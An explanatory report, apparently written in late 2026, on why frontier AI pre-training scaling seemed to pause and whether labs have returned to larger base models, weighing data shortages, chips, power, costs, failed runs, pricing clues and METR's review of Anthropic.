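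Rewriting a page with a language model can't add facts that neither the page nor the model contained. Synthetic text is more promising in mathematics and programming, where software can reject wrong answers and the correct ones may be new. For other subjects, labs need to choose carefully what to rewrite and how. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared combinations of instructions, source texts and rewriting models by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each. The best combination was then used to produce 486 billion tokens.

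DeepSeek distinguishes useful synthetic text from filler. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the company removed poor machine translations and text from weaker models, treating them as hidden duplicates. Synthetic text can also enter training data by accident. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not deliberately add any to V3's pre-training data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models.

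### Buying and finding other data

OpenAI buys access to some data that other developers can't download. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions partnerships for paywalled content and archives. Paying people to write enough new text for general pre-training would be much harder. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for new writing makes more sense for small collections of expert work.

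Social networks and messaging services hold much larger amounts of private text, about a quadrillion tokens each by the same study's estimate. Adding both to the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half if demand keeps growing at its current rate. A lab probably couldn't use most of this text, since rival companies own it, much of it is low quality, and training on private messages would violate users' privacy.

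Code is a better-tested substitute. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code with ordinary text in ten proportions and found that adding code could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks that involved only ordinary language. Most developers already train on a lot of code, so they have probably gained much of this benefit.

Images and video add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that training on text and images together improved performance on both. It is unclear how much text a lab could replace with images without weakening a model's language or reasoning ability.

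Better filtering raises the quality of a lab's text but leaves less of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which selecting better text helped about as much as collecting 20% more. Redwood Research points out that once a lab can identify most of the best text, enlarging the training set mainly adds worse text. The added tokens are then less valuable than the earlier ones, even if the web still has plenty of text left.

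### Did a shortage cause the disappointment of 2024?

OpenAI researchers reportedly blamed a lack of good text for Orion's small gains, and Sutskever later argued that the internet's limited supply of data would end pre-training in its current form. Others expect data to become a constraint only after 2026. They argue that few models released by then had tested a much larger pre-training run, and that labs had seen the shortage coming for years and had time to find ways to use data more efficiently. According to Villalobos and colleagues, Amodei in 2023 put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at only 10%.

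A simple shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain Orion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations needs about 32 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in the same year as GPT-4.5, on slightly more than that. OpenAI could also have made four passes over 8 trillion tokens with little harm to the model's performance, if the results of small experiments on repeated data hold for such large models.

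A shortage of good text is more plausible. A larger model trained on mediocre text can lower its loss by memorizing obscure facts without getting much better at reasoning. If this happened at OpenAI, the loss would have fallen as expected while users saw little improvement in the model's skills. Chen's claim that scaling had continued would then be consistent with his colleagues' complaints about data. But Redwood Research notes that more pre-training may bring small returns even when the text is reasonably good, and that the public evidence fits this explanation equally well.

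If a shortage of good text held Orion back, better synthetic text or expert writing should make larger base models worthwhile again. If returns are low even on good text, more data won't help much, and labs will need better training methods or much larger increases in compute. To tell these explanations apart, a lab would have to train two large models of the same size, one on better data than the other, and compare their performance on tasks as well as their losses. No lab has published such a test at frontier scale.

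### What can't outsiders see?

OpenAI has not disclosed the full training data for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, according to *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026). For GPT-4, *Dolma* (2024) reports that OpenAI described the data as coming from the internet and outside suppliers, mostly from before September 2021, but did not give its total size. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many unique tokens OpenAI has, how often it repeats them, or how much of the text was generated by models.

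The quality of private data is even harder to judge than its size. Villalobos and colleagues note that researchers have no standard measure of data quality. In practice, comparing two collections means training a model on the same amount of each and seeing which model performs better, which requires access to both. A lab could have far fewer tokens than its rivals and still be further from a shortage if it owns better text or knows which parts are worth repeating.

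## Did chips, power and money hold back larger training runs?

A shortage of chips explains why no lab is known to have trained a model with 10^27 operations by mid-2025. A new GPT generation would have needed roughly that many. The shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI gave GPT-5 less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI already had enough chips to repeat the larger run. By the end of 2025, the biggest labs could have trained a model with 10^27 operations without shutting down their products, so a shortage of chips is a much weaker explanation after that date.

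### What could the largest sites train?

The compute that a cluster delivers is the number of chips times their top speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. For the 100,000 H100s assumed in the outside estimate for GPT-4.5, three months at 40% utilisation give

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10^26 operations

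*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) calls 30% a good rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips, and that figure gives a result of 2.3 × 10^26.

A one-gigawatt site in 2026 delivers about ten times as much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 powered chips equal to 1.74 million H100s, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so one million per gigawatt is a reasonable round figure for 2026. At 40% utilization, that many chips would perform 3.1 × 10^27 operations in three months, about 155 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25.

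The table shows how long a run of 10^27 operations would have taken on the largest known site of each period, again at 40% utilisation. The sizes from 2024 onwards come from Epoch AI, which measures them in H100 equivalents. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, puts GPT-4's cluster at about 24,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Estimated training runs of the time | Time for 10^27 operations |
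|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's cluster | 7,200 | GPT-4: 2 × 10^25 | 11 years |
| September 2024 | xAI's Colossus 1 | 100,000 | GPT-4.5: 3 × 10^26; Grok 3: 3 to 4.6 × 10^26 | 289 days |
| February 2025 | xAI's Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| June 2025 | Amazon's New Carlisle site, used by Anthropic | 300,000 | | 96 days |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | | 62 days |
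| May 2026 | Meta's Prometheus | 760,000 | | 38 days |

OpenAI had less room for a larger run than this table suggests. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The largest OpenAI site in Epoch AI's data for March 2025 had about 150,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^27 operations started there that month would have taken 193 days and ended in September, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, with post-training still to do. But *AI data centers* estimates that Epoch AI's data cover only 44% of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI may have had a larger site that isn't in the data. It could also have linked several sites, at some loss of efficiency.

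xAI, the lab with the most chips in one place, carried out the largest known training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the record, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had reached 10^27, but calls them dubious.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the closed models of 2026. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov guesses 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a model that he thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. He seems to base this largely on the hardware available, so his guess isn't independent evidence that training runs have grown to match that hardware. Benchmark scores don't help much either. Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by searching for scores as high as those of models known to be that large. Reasoning training has since raised scores with little extra compute, so a high score is now weaker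 evidence of a large training run.

A lab that runs out of chips has to wait a long time for more. The largest data centres now take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI, and the chips arrive in stages. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026. Josh You told Transformer that to train a model a hundred times larger every two years, capacity would have to grow tenfold each year, which he considered unrealistic. He thought one every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold each year. In 2025 he expected no new run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

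### Who else needed the chips?

A lab's total compute is a better guide than its largest site to how much capacity for other work it had to give up for a larger run. A three-month run of 10^27 operations needs about 320,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's central estimates of OpenAI's fleet are 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The run would have tied up 83% of the fleet at the end of 2024, but only 18% a year later (15% to 26% across Epoch AI's range for 2025).

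Serving customers took a large part of the rest. Reported figures suggest OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. In 2025 the two were about equal. These figures are rough because the 2024 numbers come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

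OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax spent most of their R&D compute budgets on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast quoted by Transformer that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long, expensive run.

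These shares are evidence against an absolute shortage of compute. A lab that spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs could double that share if it believed a larger model was worth the lost experiments. However, it would have to free the chips at the same time and in places with fast enough connections, so the spending figures overstate how easily it could do this.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also takes more chip time per operation than pre-training, because much of it consists of generating text, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu therefore assume a lower utilisation for RL. If RL runs at a third of the utilisation of pre-training, a lab that uses the same number of operations for both needs three times as many chip-hours for RL.

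Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI might have weighed these uses. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, at a hundredth of the cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $2 million on post-training with these methods lets a lab cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies by benchmark.

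Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI didn't have time to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because experiments on larger models take longer and competitors were gaining ground. OpenAI's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion while the final training run for its main model got smaller. This fits a change of priorities better than a simple shortage of compute.

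### Why are very large models costly to serve?

A lab also needs suitable hardware to run a larger model after training it. To generate each token, the chips must read from their memory the parameters the model uses for that token. A large model has to be split among many chips, which exchange results for every token. This works well within a group of chips joined by very fast links. If the model doesn't fit in one group, the results have to cross a slower network, so replies take longer and chips sit idle. The chips' memory must also hold a record of each conversation, and long reasoning makes that record larger.

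These groups differ greatly in size. The figures below come from Nesov's posts, except those for Google's Ironwood. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* gives the number of Ironwood chips in a group, and Patel and colleagues say each chip has as much memory as one in Nvidia's GB200 system.

| System | Memory in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|
| Nvidia servers with eight chips (H100 to B200) | 0.6 to 1.5 terabytes |
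| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 terabytes |
| Google Trillium | 8 terabytes |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 racks with 72 chips | 14 to 20 terabytes |
| Google Ironwood, 256 chips | About 49 terabytes |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, 576 chips, planned | 147 terabytes |

GPT-4.5, at an estimated seven terabytes, would fit in a single GB200 rack with nearly half the memory free. This makes RL on a model of that size more practical.

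Nesov argues in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that this difference held OpenAI back more than its rivals because it depended on Nvidia, which he thinks was about a year behind Google and Amazon in systems that can serve models with trillions of parameters. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he says that most models up to 2025 were smaller than the training compute of 2024 justified, or hadn't received the full benefit of RL. If he is right, serving capacity limited labs as well as training capacity. His account explains why GPT-4.5 was so expensive and short-lived, but it relies on guesses about the size of closed models.

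The newer systems run models more efficiently. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That doesn't free chips for training if people use the models more, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

### Google had the chips

Google's case is the hardest to explain by a lack of hardware. According to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Google already had more than a gigawatt of liquid-cooled TPUs, its own AI chips, in late 2024, when the next Gemini was reportedly falling short. SemiAnalysis thought Google's models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's, despite Google having more compute, because Google was behind in synthetic data, RL and model design.

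Google DeepMind can use only part of Google's compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets about half, with cloud customers and recommendation systems using much of the rest. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI's. Patel and colleagues say that electric power is Google's main bottleneck and that signing a contract with a new data-centre supplier can take up to three years.

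Google has since chosen to sell a lot of its capacity. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimate that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Google may prefer the cloud revenue, but the sales show that compute for its own models was not its only priority. Google's experience makes it unlikely that a lack of chips alone explains the industry-wide pause.

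### Did training runs fail?

Faulty training runs could have caused the same pause, even at a lab with plenty of chips. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pre-training run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. They made the claim in one sentence, without naming a source or describing what went wrong, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

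The wording could also cover GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released but soon withdrew from its API. "Not broadly deployed" could mean that a run failed or that the finished model cost too much to serve. In the second case, the claim would support the hardware explanation.

A report by The Information points more clearly to technical faults. According to an account of it on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*), Mark Chen told OpenAI staff in late 2025 that the company had solved key problems in pre-training. OpenAI had reportedly applied fixes for earlier bugs to a new model called Garlic. The improvements reportedly let a smaller model hold knowledge that had previously required a larger one, a gain that more chips would not have produced. The report is in tension with Chen's public statement in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 proved the company could continue to scale.

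Kan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pre-training issues. Patel and colleagues also wrote for SemiAnalysis, so the two accounts aren't independent. Together with The Information's report, they make it plausible that faults contributed to OpenAI's pause. They aren't evidence about Anthropic or Google, and Patel and colleagues contrast OpenAI's trouble with Google's success in training Gemini 3 on TPUs.

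### How far could training runs still grow?

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. To get there from Grok 4 by the end of 2030, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year, which is slower than the fourfold annual growth the study started from.

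The analysts estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
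| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits a run because each parameter update has to wait for the previous one. A lab can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount this brings little benefit, so adding chips no longer shortens the run. The main limits on chip production are high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory mounted next to the processor) and the packaging that joins it to the processor.

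Power is likely to be the first limit. The study starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of installed power. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large. The analysts expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

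The assumption about longer runs may be too generous. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that, if the paper's trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts.

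Nesov expects money to run short before 2030. His argument in *Slowdown After 2028* uses the cost of the largest training systems:

| Year | Training system | Cost | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4 billion to $5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | $22 billion to $28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028, if the trend continues | | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
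| 2030, if the trend continues | | $770 billion | |

The compute of these systems grew 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, mostly because companies spent more. Nesov thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without rising budgets, compute can grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years.

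One reader objected that the supply of chips will keep growing. He expected 1.3 times as many chips and 1.2 times the performance each year, or 1.56-fold growth overall, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. He also suggested that chip makers would have to cut their profit margins, but Nesov replied that eliminating them entirely would save less than three years. Another reader pointed out that labs take time to learn to use new hardware, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not visibly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

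Planned sites already fall short of Nesov's projection for 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI projected for January of that year, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the system in his table. At 40% utilisation, it could deliver 1.2 × 10^28 operations in three months. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for a single campus in 2030, and Hyperion would have two more years to expand. Nesov has also lowered his own figures, and now guesses 2 × 10^28 operations for a model in 2028 and 2 × 10^29 for one in 2031, about a year later than Epoch AI's study projected.

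Construction showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. The record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grow faster than that, each will take a larger share of the world's new chips than the last.

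Budgets are already under pressure. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would need savings, borrowing or new shares to expand further. Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter and was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But two more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's bill to about $640 billion a year, so its spending will have to slow by about 2028 unless its revenue grows on a similar scale.

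## Have the labs gone back to larger base models?

Anthropic has gone back to larger base models, and OpenAI probably has too. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, belongs to a new class above the company's Opus models. OpenAI reportedly finished pre-training a new base model, code-named Spud, in March. Google credited better pre-training for much of the improvement in Gemini 3 but did not say whether the model was larger. None of the three companies has published parameter counts or training compute for these models, so outsiders can't tell how large any increase was.

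### Google

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. That day Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that both pre-training and post-training had improved. He said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". His claim is better evidence than the anonymous reports of 2024 because he is a named researcher with access to the measurements. But he gave no loss or compute figure, and he was promoting a launch, as Chen had been with GPT-4.5.

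Gemini 3 made a stronger impression on competitors than GPT-4.5 had. 华尔街见闻 reported that two weeks after the launch, Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI and told staff to put improving ChatGPT first. His reaction suggests that Gemini 3 was a good model, but it isn't evidence that pre-training was the reason.

Pre-training can also improve without a larger model. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with $1.25 and $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a small increase would be consistent with a model of similar size that had better training data or methods.

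In July 2026, a headline on 华尔街见闻 said Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model because the model's coding fell short of expectations. Google announced Gemini 4 at the end of September, but it does not appear to have published the model's size or training compute.

### Anthropic

Until 2026 Anthropic sold its Claude models in three sizes, called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In March 2026 Fortune reported that a draft announcement, which Anthropic had left publicly accessible by mistake, described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview the following month and limited access to roughly 50 partners, citing the risk that others would use it for cyberattacks. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* raised the possibility that such warnings also hid a lack of compute to serve the model to the public.

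Size may not have been the only change. In its system card for Mythos, Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to human research and withheld the details as too sensitive. The AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, infers that Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully. If so, larger models had been possible for some time but were not worth building until a new method made them useful. That would fit the view that labs had postponed larger models, but it rests on the blogger's inference.

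Anthropic has since trained stronger models that it hasn't released. Its August 2026 risk report describes a Model 1 broadly similar to Mythos and a Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the later public version, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. The training runs of Models 2, 3 and 4 ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

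These need not be new base models. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and thinks they are different versions of the same pre-trained models. A lab can produce several models from one base by changing the post-training, so we can't tell from a series of stronger releases how often it repeats pre-training.

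### OpenAI

华尔街见闻 reports that SemiAnalysis believes o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on base models from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI has never confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI's main models improved for well over a year with little change to the base, and a new base model would be a change of course.

In December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun work on a replacement, an "even bigger and better" model using lessons from Garlic, the smaller model that tested its pre-training fixes. In March 2026, Altman told staff in a memo that pre-training of Spud was complete and that he expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. OpenAI was also closing its video app Sora to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relays The Information's account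 of the memo.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed to Big Technology that Spud was "a new pre-train" and said it would solve much harder problems. He also spoke of "big model smell", the sense that a larger model understands requests more easily. The remark implies that Spud is large, and Big Technology calls it massive, but neither Brockman nor the publication gives a figure for its size.

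Spud most likely became GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The timing fits Altman's forecast, though neither Altman in his memo nor Brockman in his interview named the release.

The evidence for still larger OpenAI models is much weaker. SemiAnalysis told clients in a July memo that OpenAI was working on a much larger model called Doug. In August an anonymous X user, ChrisGPT, claimed that Doug would be OpenAI's largest pre-training run so far and was separate from GPT-6.

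Another X user, Leo, contradicted this, saying OpenAI planned to use Doug as the base of GPT-6. The Russian article *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* reports that he also claimed OpenAI had finished pre-training Doug's successor, Bel. He said Bel had more than 10 trillion parameters and was similar in size to GPT-4.5. Even if he is right, Bel would only be a return to the scale of early 2025, unless OpenAI trained it on far more text. The losses OpenAI published in November 2026 are better evidence than any of these leaks.

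### The labs that disclose more

Chinese companies that release their models' parameters provide the firmest figures. The last column below shows training compute, estimated by applying the usual formula to the active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
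| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek returned to larger pre-training, using about three times as much compute for V4-Pro as for V3. Most of the increase came from training on more text, since the number of parameters used per token grew by only a third. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 may have more total parameters than V4-Pro. A July headline on 华尔街见闻 calls it a "3T" model, presumably meaning three trillion parameters. These models show that Chinese labs are still scaling up, but even V4-Pro used too little compute to test whether scaling works beyond the size of GPT-4.5.

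Among American labs, xAI has been unusually open about model size. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had three trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have six trillion. The Grok 5 figure was a plan, and he did not say how many tokens the model would be trained on. Meta announced Muse Spark in April 2026 without disclosing its parameter count or the number of training tokens.

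The evidence varies in quality as well as in what it supports:

| Lab | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro is larger than V3 and saw more text | Confirmed, with figures |
| Google | Pre-training improved greatly for Gemini 3 | Confirmed by a named researcher, without figures |
| Anthropic | Mythos is larger than Opus | Reported from a company draft |
| OpenAI | Spud is a new base model | Confirmed by its president, without figures |
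| OpenAI | Spud finished pre-training in March 2026 | Reported |
| xAI | Grok 5 will have six trillion parameters | Stated by Musk as a plan |
| OpenAI | Doug is much larger than earlier models | Rumour, with an analyst memo behind it |
| OpenAI | Bel has more than 10 trillion parameters | Rumour from one anonymous account |

### What price and speed reveal about size

Outsiders often estimate a model's size from its price. On the same chips, kept equally busy, a model with five times as many active parameters costs roughly five times as much to run. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times its price for Opus 4.6. The price is evidence that Mythos is larger, but it doesn't establish that the model is five times as large.

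A company can change its prices without changing the size of its models. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5 in November. Mythos costs five times as much as the newer Opus models but only 1.7 times as much as Opus 4.1. The prices don't show whether Anthropic made Opus smaller, found cheaper hardware or accepted a lower profit margin.

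Comparing model sizes across companies is even harder. If price were proportional to size, GPT-4.5 would be three times as large as Mythos based on input prices, but only 1.2 times as large based on output prices. A company short of chips may also set a high price to limit demand.

Speed offers a second clue. Because the chips must read all the active parameters for every token, the shortest possible time per token is

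time = bytes of active parameters / combined memory bandwidth

Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters stored at one byte each. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so each token takes at least 7.5 milliseconds, or at most 134 tokens a second. Sixteen chips double the limit to 268 if the model can be split among them without loss. An outsider who estimates the model's size from its speed without knowing the number of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two. Software that drafts several tokens at once and has the large model check them can also raise the speed.

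In *tdko's Shortform*, tdko used GPT-5's cost and speed to guess that it was about as large as GPT-4.1. A reader objected that GPT-5 sends each question to one of several models, so users don't know which one they are timing. The reply was that this happens only in ChatGPT, and that developers can select the model directly. That answers the objection, but the guess still depends on OpenAI's hardware and profit margin.

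Price and speed are also weak evidence of total size in a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as V3 but needs only 1.3 times as much compute per token. Price and speed also don't show how much text a model was trained on, so its training compute stays uncertain. Price is most useful when one company sells two models at the same time, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Opus. Even then, it is better evidence of which model is larger than of how much larger.

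### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, which made the time-horizon measurements, has seen much more than outsiders can infer from prices. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. It lists one publication from that day as a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR says it accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

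The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in several areas, and measures of progress in pre-training and RL. They concluded, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

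Part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in its document for the Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

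METR is confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster. It attributes most of the acceleration (about 80%, by an uncertain estimate) to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Training compute may have kept growing at its old pace, and larger runs may have helped as much as before, while something else improved faster. If, for illustration, compute had supplied half of the earlier progress and still supplied the same amount, everything else would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

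Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore can't tell from the public version how much Anthropic's larger base models helped, although METR saw relevant data.

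METR also looked for obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data and training compute, and found no significant ones. Its assessment changed several times as it learned more, so it has little confidence in this conclusion. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that a data shortage was about to end progress at Anthropic.

### One jump or a steeper trend?

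Ord accepts METR's data but interprets the scores differently. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, after allowing for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

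The two-line formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index makes the disagreement clearer once it has an extra term for model size:

score = a + b × t + J × M + c × max(0, t − T)

In the new term, M is 1 for a Mythos-class model and 0 for any other, and J is the one-time gain from belonging to that class. As before, b is the old rate of progress and c is the change in that rate after date T. Without J, the whole rise after T has to be fitted as a steeper slope, so a jump in model size can look like faster progress. The search for a break in Epoch AI's index around o1 had the same problem.

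Anthropic's own analysis from April 2026 shows how sensitive such fits are when few models are available. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the slope of Anthropic's trend increased either 1.9-fold (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) or 4.3-fold (from 15.7 to 67.4), depending on where the break was placed. The essay converts the jump in index score to METR's time horizon and gets 87 hours for Mythos, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. METR's tasks were too short to test the 87-hour estimate.

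The old rate was 15.5 points a year, so 1.9 times that rate is about 29 points a year and 1.4 times is about 22. The disputed difference is about 8 points before rounding, which Ord attributes to a single increase in model size. If he is right and Anthropic doesn't enlarge its models again, the following year's gain should be about 22 points instead of 29.

When dprkay refitted METR's published chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay assumed that the acceleration began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, which gave researchers time to learn to use it. The chart has wide margins of error, but the fits suggest there could have been both a jump and a moderate acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had earlier brought the same combination.

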